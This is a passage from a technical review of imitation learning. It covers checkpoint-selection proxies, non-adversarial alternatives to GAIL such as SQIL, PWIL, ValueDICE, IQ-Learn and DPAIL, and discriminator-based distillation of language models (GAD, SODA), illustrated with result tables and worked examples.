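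As it trains, this network assigns lower rewards to the same behavior, so on Hopper, Ant and Walker the policy's learned return rose and then fell, while the true return did not. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the policy's return by the return that the same network assigns to the demonstration. Suppose the network assigns 600 to the policy and 1,000 to the demonstration early in training, and 450 and 500 later. The policy's return has fallen by a quarter, but its relative return has risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

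Blind model selection means choosing a checkpoint without the true reward. The table shows how much true return this lost compared with the best checkpoint, averaged over five seeds. PWIL used a Wasserstein distance to select checkpoints, and CFIL, an adversarial method built on density models, used the policy's training loss.

| Task | TDIL, relative return | PWIL | CFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 2% | 17% | 7% |
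| Hopper | 4% | 31% | 4% |
| Ant | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 18% | 3% |
| Walker | 3% | 45% | 50% |

Another method, f-IRL, lost 92% on the Walker. But each method had its own selection rule, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the rule and the stability of training. If a method reaches expert level and stays there, almost any late checkpoint is good. CFIL did about as well as TDIL on three tasks, even though CFIL's rule seems unlikely to be reliable. Applying all the rules to the same saved checkpoints would show how much the relative return contributes.

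The ratio is also less suited to an ordinary discriminator. TDIL's network learns mostly from the policy's own transitions, whereas a GAIL discriminator can memorize the demonstrations. Memorization makes the expert's score very high and every policy's ratio very low. Using held-out demonstrations for the expert's score would reduce this problem. The ratio is not meaningful for the logit reward, which can be negative. For GAIL, the ratio is a reasonable way to compare neighboring checkpoints in one run, but no evidence yet shows that it works for comparing runs with different discriminator settings.

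### Recent work on choosing robot policies

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns robot policies trained by behavior cloning, which take time to test on real machines. The goal is to rank these policies using only recordings. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that validation loss is a poor predictor of success, and two later studies help explain why.

Cowling compared 82 checkpoints on held-out demonstrations and in 930 trials in which a real robot arm had to drop a ball in a basket. More training data lowered the action error on the demonstrations and raised the success rate in the trials. But among policies trained on the same data, the error did not predict which seed would do better. Across types of policy, ranking by error nearly reversed the ranking by success, partly because the errors covered different time spans. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials,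 and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its starting position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured action error only during decisive moments such as a grasp, which a vision-language model marked in the recordings. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between this error and success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary action error (−1 would be perfect). The new measure also allowed for small timing differences, so the choice of moments may not account for the whole improvement.

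Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, go further and let an early mistake reduce the credit for every later step. At each step, they compare the policy's action with the recorded one. A difference within the normal variation among successful recordings at similar states scores 1, and a difference twice as large as that variation scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. For each step, they multiply all the scores up to that point, then average the products. In a recording of 100 steps, a single error that scores 0.37 gives a final score of 0.49 if it occurs at step 20 and 0.87 if it occurs at step 80.

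On eight simulated two-armed tasks, the rank correlation with success was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for action error (+1 is perfect). One experiment added noise to a trained policy, either throughout the task or only while the robot aligned a lid with a box. The action error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but success fell by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second. RACE also ranked policies well in 1,800 trials on a real robot.

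However, RACE has its own settings. Across the simulated tasks and three kinds of recordings, the correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned to each task and 0.69 with shared settings. The lower figure is a better guide for someone who has no success rates to tune with.

Adversarial imitation already requires the policy to act in an environment, so its users can measure state distance with little extra work. This measurement would immediately reveal an arm that never moves. The recording-based scores are more useful as a second check, or for deciding which policies trained in simulation to try first on a physical robot.

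### When proxies disagree

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compared several models with held-out behavior from a highway driving task. In one run, GAIL was far better than a variant called Option-GAIL at predicting individual actions, but the two were about equal at matching the recorded crash rate. GAIL's most likely action was the recorded one 61% of the time, compared with 17% for Option-GAIL, while their crash rates differed from the recorded rate by 0.271 and 0.269.

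An invented example shows how such a disagreement can arise. A robot arm has 200 steps to put a cup on a shelf. In the demonstrations, the cup stands on the table for 60 steps and on the shelf for the remaining 140. The state distance uses only the cup's height, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Behavior | Action error | State distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copies the expert closely but fails to close the gripper | 0.010 | 1.53 |
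| B | Moves slightly differently and lifts the cup 5 steps late | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Policy A has an error of 0.005 on 198 steps and 0.5 on the two steps where the gripper should close, for an average of 0.010. Policy B has an error of 0.025 on every step. Action error therefore ranks A above B, although A never lifts the cup.

The standard deviation of the cup's height in the demonstrations is 0.458 times the height of the shelf, so the shelf is 2.18 standard deviations above the table. With A, the cup is at the wrong height for 70% of the steps, which gives a distance of 0.7 × 2.18 = 1.53. With B, it is at the wrong height for only 2.5% of the steps, so state distance correctly favors B.

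State distance can fail too, because it ignores the order of states. A third policy could leave the cup on the table for 30 steps, keep it on the shelf for 140 and then put it back on the table for the last 30. Its state distance would be zero, but the cup would end up in the wrong place. Zhu and Wang saw a real robot policy similarly take an object off its plate again. Adding elapsed time to the state, or comparing final states separately, would catch this.

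### A procedure

For a system with a simulator and a modest number of demonstrations, the evidence supports the following approach.

1. Set aside a few complete demonstrations, for example 5 of 25. Measure the state distance between these and the training demonstrations, using the same number of episodes as in later comparisons. This shows roughly how low a good policy can score.
2. Fix the proxy before training. State distance is the best default. Decide in advance which variables to include and how to scale them, because a variable that hardly changes in the demonstrations can dominate the distance after rescaling. For images, the distance needs a feature vector, and the choice of features can introduce the same shortcuts as in a discriminator.
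3. Tune only the few settings that mattered most in controlled comparisons, and leave the rest at values that have worked elsewhere.
4. Run each promising configuration with several seeds and compare the medians. Then repeat the winner with new seeds, since the best of 25 configurations is partly the luckiest.
5. Save checkpoints throughout training and choose one by the proxy. Score the finalists again on new episodes, so that a lucky measurement doesn't decide.
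6. Watch the chosen policy act, including from starting positions that the demonstrations don't cover. If a second proxy disagrees with the first, look for the moment in the episode that explains it.

Sometimes the policy is used for a later task with its own metric, which may be a better proxy than similarity to the expert. *Beyond Content* (2026) used GAIL to infer social media users' policies, and chose hyperparameters by how well classifiers performed on those policies. The final score should then come from data that wasn't used to choose the hyperparameters.

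Watching a policy run can rule it out if it fails obviously, but telling two good policies apart takes many trials. If one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 80%, then with 50 trials each the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses statistical tests that allow trials to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In one of its comparisons on a real robot, 150 trials per policy were enough to reach a conclusion, but in another 200 were not.

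## Matching the expert without an adversarial game

Adversarial systems are hard to tune largely because the reward changes with every discriminator update. Some methods avoid this by fixing the reward before training, which turns imitation into ordinary reinforcement learning. Others merge the reward with the critic, or build the discriminator so that training it also produces the new policy. Most of these methods are simpler to run than GAIL, though some are more adversarial than they appear.

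### Constant rewards: SQIL and D2-Imitation

The simplest reward comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*. Every demonstrated transition earns 1, and every transition the policy collects earns 0. Half of each batch comes from each source, and the critic minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and

r + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q. The high value of demonstrated states spreads backward to the states that lead to them, so the policy learns to return after a mistake.

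In effect, this reward still changes. If a state-action pair occurs in both the demonstrations and the replay buffer, the squared error makes the critic fit the average reward, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_R), where ρ_R is the buffer's occupancy measure. This average equals the output D of an ideal discriminator trained on the same data, and it falls from 1 to ½ as the buffer fills with expert-like behavior. Reddy and colleagues noticed this decay and found it harmless if they ended training once the critic's error stopped falling. SQIL has no discriminator that can learn faster than the policy, but a large critic can still memorize the demonstrated pairs. SQIL also needs the expert's actions, and its inventors haven't proved that it matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

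They tested it on a car-racing game with image inputs, starting the car either along the track, as in the demonstrations, or turned by 90 degrees. These are mean scores over three seeds:

| Method | Usual start | Turned start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Behavioral cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| Random policy | −68 | −21 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

SQIL showed a real advantage over behavioral cloning from the turned start. The comparison with GAIL is less informative, because GAIL did no better than a random policy even from the usual start, and V-MAIL later succeeded at car racing with a discriminator. On three Atari games, SQIL beat a version of GAIL with absorbing states, but GAIL with its original, always positive reward did better than SQIL on Breakout and about as well on Space Invaders.

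In a lunar landing game with unfamiliar starting positions, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time, compared with 67% for GAIL and 7% for cloning. An ablation removed each of the two things SQIL adds to cloning. SQIL's success rate fell to 12% without the policy's own data and to 41% with a discount factor of zero, which removes all information about consequences.

SQIL gives a policy's transition a reward of 0 even if the expert would have taken the same action. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* addresses this with two buffers. It first trains a discriminator to separate the expert's actions from random actions in the same states, then stops training it. For each transition the policy collects, the discriminator estimates the probability that the action is the expert's. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the transition goes into a positive buffer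 that also holds the demonstrations. Otherwise it goes into a second buffer. The critic trains on both, with a reward of 1 for transitions in the positive buffer and 0 for the rest.

This removes the alternation, but the method relies entirely on a classifier that never improves. Random actions are easy negatives. With six torques between −1 and 1, only about one random action in 16,000 comes within 0.2 of the expert's on every joint, so the classifier gets little information about the boundary between good and bad actions. It also has to classify data from states that the expert never visited. A bad transition that enters the positive buffer keeps its reward of 1. The theory assumes a deterministic expert, although the method also did well in tests with stochastic experts.

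### Random Expert Distillation

A fixed reward can also take values between 0 and 1. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea as the novelty score that Hussenot and colleagues tested. It trains one network to reproduce a fixed random network's outputs on the expert's state-action pairs, and the trained network's error L is usually larger on other pairs. The reward is exp(−σL), with σ chosen so that most demonstrated pairs earn close to 1. With σ = 5, an error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.95 and an error of 1 gives 0.007.

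With four demonstrations, the method (RED) scored 4,481 on Walker with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL scored 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. RED also beat GAIL on Reacher and Ant, but lost on Half-Cheetah, 3,072 to GAIL's 4,516. On Half-Cheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a cloned policy, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward helps the policy explore.

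RED also gives a posture the same reward however often the policy returns to it, whereas a discriminator lowers the reward for a posture that the policy overuses. If the demonstrations begin with the robot standing still, a policy that never moves could earn nearly the maximum reward. A very random expert causes a different problem, because its data may eventually cover every action, so that RED rewards them all equally.

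*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that sparse demonstrations are another weakness. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that RED can struggle when the first policy is far from the expert, or when its inputs are the large vectors of a learned environment model. The newer method therefore estimates the learner's distribution as well as the expert's. This helps with exploration, but the reward again depends on what the learner does.

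### PWIL: a reward from distances

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) prevents the policy from collecting the same reward repeatedly. At every step, it matches the policy's state-action pair to the nearest expert pair still available, then removes that expert pair for the rest of the episode. The total matched distance is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, and can exceed it because PWIL makes each match before the policy takes its next step.

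Suppose states are points on a line. The expert visited 0, 4 and 7, and the policy visits 1, 5 and 2, in that order.

| Policy's state | PWIL's match | Distance | Best match in hindsight | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | | 5 |

On the Walker, a matched distance of d gives a reward of about 5·exp(−1.04d). Under this formula, the three steps above would earn 1.76, 1.76 and 0.03. The last step would have earned 0.62 if the expert's state at 4 had still been available. The same state can therefore earn different rewards depending on earlier steps in the episode, which are not part of the critic's input. In practice, the matched distance stayed close to the true Wasserstein distance. When demonstrations contain fewer pairs than an episode has steps, several steps can match the same expert pair before it is removed.

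PWIL's final performance was better than Discriminator-Actor-Critic's on four of six MuJoCo tasks, about equal on Walker and worse on Reacher. The largest gap was on Humanoid, where PWIL scored over 7,000 with one demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues also tried 729 settings of Discriminator-Actor-Critic on Humanoid, and only seven averaged above 1,000. But Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed less interaction than PWIL on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Reacher, not counting the interaction spent on tuning.

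In PWIL's ablations, leaving expert pairs available after a match, which makes the reward similar to RED's, caused large drops on Ant, Walker and Half-Cheetah. Computing distances without dividing each variable by its standard deviation hurt performance on every task except Hopper. PWIL's reward has only two settings, but the method also fills the replay buffer with 50,000 copies of expert pairs. When TD3 replaced the original learning algorithm, the best number of copies differed between tasks.

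PWIL can work without the expert's actions. With a distance based on states alone, it learned useful behavior on all six tasks. It also learned to open a door from images, after a separate network had learned a distance from 25 human demonstrations. The designer still has to find a distance that reflects the task, and for images that distance must itself be trained and validated.

### ValueDICE keeps the min-max problem

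A different approach is to remove the separate reward. ValueDICE, the method in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, starts from a formula for the reverse KL divergence:

−KL = min over x of log mean_E[eˣ] − mean_π[x].

The last term needs fresh policy data. ValueDICE replaces x with ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the current policy. Summed over an episode with discounting, each −γν cancels against the next step's ν, leaving only ν at the start. The training problem becomes

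max over π, min over ν: log mean_E[exp(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′))] − (1 − γ) mean[ν(s₀, a₀)].

This objective uses only expert transitions and starting states. At the optimum, ν is the expected sum of future log(ρ_π/ρ_E), so it works like a critic with the sign reversed, and the policy chooses actions with low ν.

ValueDICE avoids the mismatch between the replay buffer and the current policy, and it has no separate reward that drifts. But π and ν still have opposing objectives, and training alternates between them, as in GAIL. The implementation keeps a gradient penalty on ν and sets the policy's learning rate 100 times lower than ν's.

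The logarithm outside the average also biases the gradient when batches are small. If the exponential is 1 for one expert pair and 9 for another, the logarithm of the average is log 5, or 1.61, but with batches of one pair, the average logarithm is only 1.10. ValueDICE worked well in experiments despite this bias. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the method's main flaws and proposes an objective without it.

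They also object that ValueDICE changes the original problem by mixing replay data into its objective when demonstrations are few. ValueDICE adds the same data to both the expert and policy distributions, so matching the expert perfectly is still the best solution. The mixture can still change how the objective ranks imperfect policies, so both positions are defensible.

### Does ValueDICE improve on cloning offline?

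In its original paper, ValueDICE outperformed behavioral cloning when given one expert trajectory and no interaction with the environment, even though both policies had the same regularization. Critics argue that such offline gains come largely from what amounts to behavioral cloning, and the formula supports their argument.

Suppose the data contains only expert transitions, each state occurs once, and ν can take any value. If the policy sometimes chooses an action b that the expert didn't take in state s, then ν(s, b) appears in the objective only with a minus sign, so raising it lowers the objective without limit. Only a policy that copies the recorded action in every recorded state avoids this, and that policy is also the solution of behavioral cloning.

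A real network can't set ν separately for each action, and the gradient penalty limits it further. The advantage over cloning in the original test therefore probably comes from regularization and how the networks generalize, since the ideal objective, when used offline, contains no information about how to recover from mistakes. Data from the policy's own experience can provide it. With ten trajectories, cloning also recovered the expert's performance, so the offline advantage matters only when demonstrations are very scarce.

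### IQ-Learn and LS-IQ

*IQ-Learn* (2021) goes further and represents both the reward and the policy with a single Q-function. As in SQIL, the policy is proportional to exp Q, and the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). Rearranging the critic's usual target gives the reward that Q implies:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ mean[V(s′)].

If Q is 2 for one action and 0 for the only other, the policy picks the first 88% of the time. If that action leads to a state with V = 1.5, its implied reward with γ = 0.99 is 2 − 1.485, or about 0.52. Every Q-function corresponds to one reward in this way, so training can search over Q directly. It maximizes

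mean_E[r_Q] − (1 − γ) mean[V(s₀)] − a penalty on r_Q.

IQ-Learn has no opposing player when the set of actions is small. With continuous actions, the sum in V has no simple formula, so IQ-Learn uses soft actor-critic and again alternates between updating a policy and a critic. It also needs the expert's actions to evaluate r_Q.

The penalty matters because it determines which rewards are possible. LS-IQ, a successor, penalizes the squared reward on both expert and learner data. With equal weights and a strength of α, the penalty described by Zhou and colleagues is

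(α/2)(½ mean_E[r²] + ½ mean_π[r²]).

For a single pair, the best reward is then

r = (2/α)(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = (2/α)(2D − 1),

where D is the output of an ideal discriminator. With α = 2, the reward always lies between −1 and 1. If the penalty covered only the expert's data, a pair that the learner visits 1,000 times as often as the expert would get a reward of about −500. Including the learner's data limits it to about −1, which removes one source of exploding Q-values.

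In the ideal case, LS-IQ's reward differs from SQIL's average reward, D, only by a constant and a scale. In both methods, then, the critic does part of what a discriminator does. Zhou and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty limits the size of the reward but doesn't necessarily make it smooth. LS-IQ can therefore still assign a reward of 1 to a demonstrated pair and −1 to a pair right beside it.

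### Discriminators that contain the new policy: ASAF and DPAIL

Adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF) keeps the discriminator but drops the reinforcement learning step. For a trajectory τ, its discriminator is

D(τ) = p_new(τ)/(p_new(τ) + p_old(τ)),

where p_old is the probability of τ under the policy that collected the latest data, and p_new its probability under the policy now in training. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so the logit is the sum of log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s) over all steps. Cross-entropy training raises the new policy's probability of expert trajectories and lowers its probability of the old policy's. The best possible discriminator has π_new equal to the expert's policy, so the next round can use π_new directly.

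ASAF needs no critic or policy gradient. However, long trajectories can saturate the discriminator. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 expert actions 1% more likely than the old policy did, the logit is already about 10. Shorter segments reduce this problem. Without a critic to pass value back from expert states, ASAF also doesn't learn how to return to them from states that only the learner visits. In those states, it learns only which of its old actions to avoid.

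ASAF requires a policy with computable action probabilities, such as a Gaussian. This excludes diffusion models, which can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. *DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by replacing the log-probabilities with errors in predicting added noise. For a policy with N denoising steps, the logit becomes the old network's squared error minus the new network's, multiplied by N. With N = 10 and squared errors of 0.5 and 0.4, the logit is 1 and D is 0.73. DRAIL's discriminator uses a similar difference to reward a separate policy, whereas DPAIL's new network is itself the policy.

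The DPAIL experiments use demonstrations with several goals or directions of movement. A score of 1 means the policy performs at expert level on its best direction or goal, so a policy can score 1 after learning only one of them. Entropy measures how evenly the policy uses the two directions on Half-Cheetah, with a maximum of 0.69. The last column averages the scores on all six tasks.

| Method | Half-Cheetah score | Half-Cheetah entropy | Ant score | Average score |
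|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAIL | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Cloning with a diffusion policy | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| GAIL | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| ASAF | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Cloning with a Gaussian policy | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

ASAF did no better on average than cloning with the same kind of policy, so much of DPAIL's success must come from the diffusion model. DPAIL's training added 0.14 to the cloned diffusion policy's average score. On the Ant, this advantage mostly disappeared with 20 demonstrations. The table doesn't include GAIL with a diffusion policy, so it can't show that removing the adversarial game helped.

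Choi and colleagues prove that each update improves a lower bound on the discriminator's objective. That objective changes when the new policy replaces the old one, so the result doesn't guarantee that the policy gets steadily closer to the expert. Choosing actions is also slow, since every decision takes N denoising steps. Planning several actions at once is faster, but long plans lowered performance because the predicted states drifted away from the real ones.

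### Matching features and scores

Matching averages is another way to avoid a trained discriminator. Generative moment matching (GMMIL) rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the expert's pairs, minus its average similarity to the policy's own pairs. The subtracted term discourages the policy from overusing particular pairs, as a discriminator would. The similarity measure is fixed, so it can't learn a new shortcut for telling the policy from the expert, but it can't learn relevant features either. Comparing every pair with every other also takes a lot of memory, more than 10 gigabytes with common settings in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*.

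Jain and colleagues proposed successor feature matching in 2024. It compares the expert's and learner's successor features, which are expected discounted sums of state features. If the expert's average speed is 3 and the learner's is 1, the gap of 2 acts as a reward weight on speed. If the learner's average speed rises to 3.5, the weight becomes −0.5 and the policy slows down. The punishment equals the current error instead of building up over time as it did in the earlier xy game, so the update is x ← x − 0.1x, and x converges to zero.

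The features can depend on states alone, so the method doesn't need the expert's actions. But policies that behave differently can have the same feature averages. A car that alternates between speeds of 0 and 6 has the same average speed as one that always drives at 3. Adding squared speed as a feature would distinguish them, so the result depends on choosing good features.

Score matching trains a network to remove noise from expert data, which teaches it the direction in which the data becomes more likely. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* uses this method to build rewards from the expert's motion before the policy starts training. If the expert always stays at one point, a state one unit away gets a penalty of 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but only 0.5 with standard deviation 1. NEAR therefore starts with the noisier, smoother rewards and moves to sharper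 ones as the policy improves.

Like RED's reward, such a reward doesn't depend on how often the policy visits a state. If the expert spends 60% of its time in posture A and 40% in B, a reward equal to the log-probability favors A at every step. Fitting a second score network to the learner's data would correct this, but the reward would then change with the learner again.

### How good the evidence is

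Most of these methods beat an adversarial baseline in the papers that introduced them, but some of those baselines were weak. GAIL failed to train in SQIL's racing test, and hardly any of the settings that Dadashi and colleagues tried for Discriminator-Actor-Critic worked on Humanoid. In a later sweep, Orsini and colleagues found much better adversarial settings for Humanoid.

In 2021, Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommended trying non-adversarial methods first, but they later revised the recommendation. The original results in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* already supported fixed rewards less than that advice suggests. GMMIL did best, but RED scored even lower than GAIL on Half-Cheetah. PPO trained on the true reward reached only 536 on the Walker, while the demonstrations averaged 1,107. This weak reinforcement learning algorithm held back every method that relied on it, which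 favored cloning. GMMIL isn't a safe choice either, since Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues couldn't get it to work on the Ant after an extensive search.

Chirra and colleagues review later work and describe the results of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with adversarial methods often equal or better. AILBoost, an adversarial method, also outperforms both. But these comparisons come from people proposing adversarial methods, who had reason to tune their own methods well.

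PWIL has some independent support. When Hussenot and colleagues reused settings from another task, PWIL did better than an adversarial method on locomotion but worse on the hand tasks. PWIL is therefore easier to set up where straight-line distance is meaningful, but not for every kind of robot.

### When to choose which

If the policy can't interact with an environment, behavioral cloning is the method to try first, with a diffusion policy if the demonstrations show several ways of doing the task. ValueDICE requires solving a min-max problem and may not outperform cloning offline.

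A fixed reward is attractive when interaction is possible but time allows only a few tuning runs. SQIL takes a few lines of code for anyone who already runs soft actor-critic and has the expert's actions. PWIL suits tasks that have few demonstrations and whose state is a short list of physical measurements, and it can work without the expert's actions. DPAIL makes decisions more slowly, but it is a good choice when demonstrations are few and the policy has to reproduce several strategies.

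Adversarial training has the advantage when nobody can specify a good distance or set of features in advance, as with many image tasks, provided the discriminator passes the tests for shortcuts. It also adapts easily to recordings without actions, because the discriminator can compare states or pairs of successive states. Chirra and colleagues note that ValueDICE and IQ-Learn are less flexible with such recordings and with reward shaping. An explicit reward makes it easy to add a penalty for energy use or collisions. A team that needs this flexibility and has the resources to tune a regularized off-policy system has little reason to avoid the discriminator.

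## Discriminator rewards for text and language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Interaction takes only the computing time needed to generate text. Since the last state contains the whole text, a discriminator can score a finished output in one pass.

### Early text GANs

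Image generators learn from the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel, because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so a text generator can't use this gradient. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats text generation as reinforcement learning. A policy gradient needs only a reward and the probability of each chosen token, and SeqGAN uses the discriminator's output for the complete sequence as the reward.

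SeqGAN scores a token in the middle of a sentence by having the current policy finish the sentence several times and averaging D over the completions. If three completions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the token's value is 0.4. With 16 completions per position, a 20-token sentence requires about 3,000 extra tokens and a 1,000-token answer about 8 million.

Yu and colleagues first trained SeqGAN's generator by maximum likelihood, the text equivalent of behavioral cloning, and then alternated between updating the generator and the discriminator. In their main test, a randomly initialized network produced the "real" data, so they could measure how probable each generated sequence was under the true distribution. SeqGAN clearly outperformed likelihood training on this measure.

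Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that the measure ignores diversity, so a generator that repeats one very probable sequence gets an excellent score. They compared the published results with a likelihood-trained model at different sampling temperatures. Temperature divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, for example, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become 97% and 3%.

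| Model | Average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

A model that writes almost the same sequence every time gets the best score. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal diversity. Likelihood training beat the adversarial models they tested at every level of diversity, except for one method without reinforcement learning, which matched it on synthetic data. They gave their own text GAN 300 tuning trials per dataset and the likelihood model a sixth as many, so the likelihood model had no tuning advantage. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion with other measures.

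### What pretrained models changed

SeqGAN's generator had to learn the language from the same dataset it was imitating. Current systems start both the policy and the discriminator from a pretrained language model, so the policy already writes fluently and the discriminator can recognize more than local word patterns. The policy's fluency leaves fewer obvious differences for the discriminator to find. Most tasks now also start from a prompt to which some answers are clearly better than others, so quality matters more than it did when models wrote arbitrary sentences.

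Reinforcement learning for text also takes less computation than it used to. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one only once it is complete. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO needs neither SeqGAN's extra completions nor a network that estimates returns.

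The objection about diversity still applies. Most recent evaluations use a judge model to rate the quality of each response, and a policy that always answers in the same style can score well.

### GAD: imitating a teacher from its text

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". If the teacher is available only through a paid interface, the student's developers see its text but not its token probabilities. They then normally use supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, which is behavioral cloning. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a discriminator and called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Training starts with a warmup and then proceeds in rounds.

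1. Sample eight student responses to each prompt.
2. Score each response with the discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output that gives one number s per response.
3. Update the student by GRPO, with s as the reward.
4. Pair each student response with the teacher's response to the same prompt, and update the discriminator to reduce −log σ(s_teacher − s_student), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

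This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a pair contains responses y and y′, one from the teacher, which writes them with probabilities p(y) and p(y′), and one from the student, with probabilities q(y) and q(y′). The odds that the teacher wrote y are p(y)q(y′) to p(y′)q(y), so an ideal discriminator has

s(y) − s(y′) = log(p(y)/q(y)) − log(p(y′)/q(y′)).

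The ideal score is therefore the log density ratio plus a constant that depends on the prompt. GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the group average, so in the ideal case GAD uses the logit reward and minimizes the reverse KL divergence. This fits a small experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which the GAD student concentrated on the parts of the teacher's distribution it could reach, while fine-tuning spread the student over the whole distribution.

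Subtracting the average also protects against some shortcuts. A formatting habit shared by every student response lowers all eight scores equally, so its effect cancels out. The effect of a discriminator's preference for long or short responses does not cancel, because length varies within a group.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the data consisted of 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and rated both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. A score of 50 means that the student's answers were rated as highly as the references. The Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters scored 49.2 after fine-tuning and 50.8 after GAD. If the reference is rated 8, this difference is about half a point. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning brought no average gain over the original model, while GAD raised the average score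 from 48.3 to 50.0.

The 7B student trained with GAD also wrote longer responses, averaging 414 tokens on the chatbot test prompts, compared with 329 for the teacher and 345 for the original student. The judge was instructed to consider the level of detail, so length may explain part of the gain. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD more than half the time, with losses below 30%, but they may like detail as well. The difference in length from the teacher's responses also means that the GAD student has not fully matched the teacher.

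Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator on a frozen student's responses and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the new student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was updated as usual, which lets it learn that such responses come from the student.

The ablations show how much GAD depends on balance between the two models. In the table, "other prompts" is the average over the three other test sets.

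| Version | Student | Chatbot prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 7B | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warmup for the student | 7B | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warmup for the discriminator | 7B | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 14B discriminator | 7B | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| GAD | 3B | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 3B | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 7B discriminator | 3B | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without its own warmup, the discriminator left the 7B student slightly worse than fine-tuning alone did. A larger discriminator didn't help. The gap between the two losses must come from how training proceeds, because an ideal cross-entropy discriminator would give the same differences between scores.

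### Does distillation need a discriminator?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, got similar results without adversarial training. They collect one response per prompt from the original student before any training, and pair it with the teacher's response. After a short fine-tuning phase, they apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same loss as GAD's discriminator but replaces the score with

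β log(q(y)/q_w(y)),

where q is the student in training, q_w is the student after fine-tuning and β is a constant. The student thus serves as its own discriminator, much as in ASAF, but its negative examples never change.

These are the scores on the chatbot prompts, where the teacher gets 51.7:

| Student | Original | Fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
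| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

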